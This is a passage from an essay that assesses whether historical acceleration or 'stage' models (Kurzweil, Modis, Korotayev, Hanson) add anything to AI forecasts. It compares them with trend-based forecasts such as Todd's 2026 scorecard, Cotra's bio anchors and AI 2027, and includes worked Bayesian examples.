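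Korotayev, whose fit produced the 2027 date, thinks the slowdown has already begun, so nothing in particular has to happen in 2027. He also disputes the historian Akop Nazaretyan's claim that several researchers independently extended the curve and almost unanimously found that it turns vertical around the middle of this century. According to Korotayev, one of them never calculated a singularity date, Kurzweil made no formal calculation from the curve, and Panov's result was 2004.

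Kurzweil's forecasts are better defined. For his Turing test forecast, people could argue about how long the judges have and how skilled they must be, but they could settle that beforehand. His 2045 date for the Singularity is harder to score because he has described the Singularity in different ways.

### Whether a near miss counts

Modis has the best claim to a successful forecast. His 2002 study led him to expect the next milestone around 2033, 38 years after the internet. He now identifies that milestone as AI and dates it to 2023. The ten-year error would be respectable if he had said in 2002 that the milestone would be AI, but he did not name it then.

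But Modis describes the forecast in two ways in the 2025 paper. In the introduction, he writes that AI was "one possible candidate" for the milestone, citing a 2022 paper of his. Later he writes that the same approach had "anticipated" AI by 2033, although the forecast was only that something important would happen.

A forecast that something important will happen around a given date is easy to fulfil. Suppose that events someone could later call milestones happen at random, once every 15 years on average. The chance that at least one falls within ten years of the date is about 74 per cent. At one every 30 years, the chance is still 49 per cent. With a tolerance of only two years, the chances fall to 23 and 12 per cent. A near miss is therefore good evidence only if the forecaster named the event and the tolerance in advance, and Modis's result should count for very little.

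Korotayev also matches a date to the wrong event. He notes that his fit to Modis's list puts the singularity in 2029, the same date Kurzweil had recently proposed. In a footnote he says that Kurzweil was predicting when people would become immortal, but that this could still count as a sort of singularity. If radical life extension, a Turing test and a cluster of inventions can all confirm the same date, the forecast will be hard to disprove.

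Modis's model also changed when AI arrived sooner than he had forecast. His 2002 curve put the internet at the peak of complexity. With a shorter gap between the internet and AI, the new fit puts the internet just before the peak. If the next milestone also comes early, he could move the peak again.

### How trends and expert judgement did

Specific predictions about AI have had a mixed record too, but anyone can check how far off they were. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would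 have done pretty well.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 per cent reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
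| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was by far the worst. In December 2024, the researchers expected the result to take about 30 years, and it took less than two. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

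Todd traces his errors mainly to two mistakes about trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow when they are low. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20 per cent. A score that starts at 5 per cent and doubles every six months reaches 80 per cent after two years, but someone who expects it to gain five points every six months would predict 25 per cent.

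In hindsight, the best simple method was to extend the recent, faster trend. But forecasters had to choose that trend before anyone knew it would last, and 18 months is a short test. Todd also found that almost everyone correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment in the wider economy. His own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

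A trend forecast can also go wrong even if the trend is right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how fast the computing power available for training was growing, allowing for better software. She then averaged five guesses about how much a human-level system would need, based for example on the brain's computing capacity. Finally, she calculated when the supply would reach that level. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

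Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's assumptions mostly held up better than her critics' did, but judges her date about twenty years too late. That judgment is based on current forecasts, since human-level AI by her definition has no agreed arrival date yet. In 2023 Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The reviewer still considers that late, and thinks this feedback can't explain the error because it had barely begun to have an effect. Cotra's report was much more useful than a date alone, because others could replace one of its estimates and see how far the date moved.

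### Credit for expecting fast change

Some stage thinkers deserve some credit for expecting fast progress when most AI researchers did not. Kurzweil has predicted for more than twenty years that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Someone who trusted him in 2024 would have been less surprised by the next two years than someone who trusted the survey of researchers. But he deserves credit mainly for his price data, which anyone could have used without believing in epochs.

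Schmidhuber also made a more specific prediction that proved right. In 2006, when most machine learning methods worked on fixed patterns, he argued that the future of AI lay in learning from sequences, such as speech. Today's language models learn from sequences of text. He based this prediction on his research into neural networks with memory rather than on the countdown. Those networks had outperformed older methods at tasks such as recognizing the order of distant events.

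Stage thinkers disagreed about how fast change would come. Modis and Korotayev expected a slowdown, and Sutton expected superintelligence to take several decades. Anyone who attributes Kurzweil's optimism to the stage model should also attribute their caution to it. People who always expect an imminent transformation will be right when one comes. Schmidhuber remarked that there had never been a shortage of prophets predicting that the end was near, so a fair record would include all the earlier ones who were wrong.

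"AI 2027", a recent stage-based scenario from the AI Futures Project, has done well as a forecast. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it predicted. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after its start would happen after about 27 to 34 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its stages were specific steps in the automation of AI research, with dates based on trends in AI systems, so its success doesn't show whether a cosmic sequence of stages can supply dates.

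### What the sequence adds to known trends

A stage model could still be useful as one piece of evidence among others. We can use Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, to calculate how much the model should change a forecast. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster already knows the trends in AI and gives a 20 per cent chance that history follows a real law of acceleration. If the law exists, there is a 90 per cent chance that lists of milestones would show the familiar pattern. If it does not, recency bias alone has an 80 per cent chance of producing the same pattern. After seeing the lists, the forecaster's credence in the law should be

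(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22 per cent

Suppose also that superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by some date if the law is real, and a 50 per cent chance if it is not. Before seeing the lists, the forecaster would put the overall probability at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 56 per cent. After seeing them, the forecaster would put it at 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.5, or about 57 per cent, an increase of less than one percentage point.

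The change is small because the pattern is almost as likely without the law as with it. Even strong evidence for the law would matter little if the law made hardly any difference to when superintelligence arrives. The table varies the chance of the pattern without the law and the size of the law's effect on arrival time. It keeps the initial credence in the law at 20 per cent and the chance of the pattern under the law at 90 per cent.

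| Chance of the pattern from bias alone | Credence in the law afterwards | Chance of superintelligence by the date, with and without the law | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 80% and 50% | 56% to 57% |
| 40% | 36% | 80% and 50% | 56% to 61% |
| 10% | 69% | 80% and 50% | 56% to 71% |
| 10% | 69% | 55% and 50% | 51% to 53% |
| 10% | 69% | 20% and 50% | 44% to 29% |

A defender of the countdown could argue for the second row, because the milestones fit the curve more tightly than random ones would. The third row would need much better evidence, such as several lists from around 1800 that implied a date near 2029. The law in the last row is like Modis's, in which the acceleration is about to end, so strong evidence for it makes superintelligence less likely by the date. The milestones therefore can't raise or lower a forecast until someone decides which law they support,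 and Kurzweil and Modis disagree about that.

Kurzweil's fifteen lists overlap and probably share the same bias, so after the first list the rest add very little evidence for the law. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. If each list favoured the law by 90 to 80, this mistake would raise the forecaster's credence in the law from 20 to 59 per cent, and the forecast from 56 to 68 per cent.

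The forecaster must also avoid counting recent progress twice. The internet and AI are on Modis's 2025 list of milestones, and they are also part of the reason people expect superintelligence soon. If the forecaster has already raised the forecast to 56 per cent because of measured trends, the same progress appearing as a milestone is not a reason to raise it again.

A long view of history could matter more for distant dates. Knowing that it is July adds little to today's satellite images when forecasting tomorrow's weather, but the season is very useful for a forecast six months ahead. Similarly, recent AI trends are most informative about the next few years, and a reliable law of history could help with the next century. So far, nobody has shown that the milestones provide such a law.

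### A reminder that growth rates change

Stage thinking is most useful as a warning against assuming that today's growth rate will last. Hanson's growth modes are an example, because the economy settled into much faster growth with farming and again with industry. A forecaster with that history in mind might have been more willing to believe in early 2025 that AI's faster pace would continue.

METR's doubling times show how much a forecast depends on the trend it assumes. Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 13-fold, and one that doubles every 131 days grows about 48-fold. A forecaster who expected a number of doublings halfway between the two would predict 25-fold growth, roughly half the growth under the faster trend.

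Hanson's figures also suggest a very rough starting probability for another change in growth mode. The economy has changed modes twice in about 27 doublings. If the world economy doubles every 19 years, that implies a chance of around 4 per cent per decade. If we count years instead of doublings, two changes in two million years imply a chance of only about one in 100,000 per decade. The history does not show which count is right, and a forecaster with current data on AI research can make a much better estimate than either.

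Growth rates have also fallen, as population growth did after the 1960s, so a forecaster should allow for both a faster and a slower trend. Evidence about AI, such as how much research it has automated and how fast computing power is growing, can then help the forecaster judge how likely each is.
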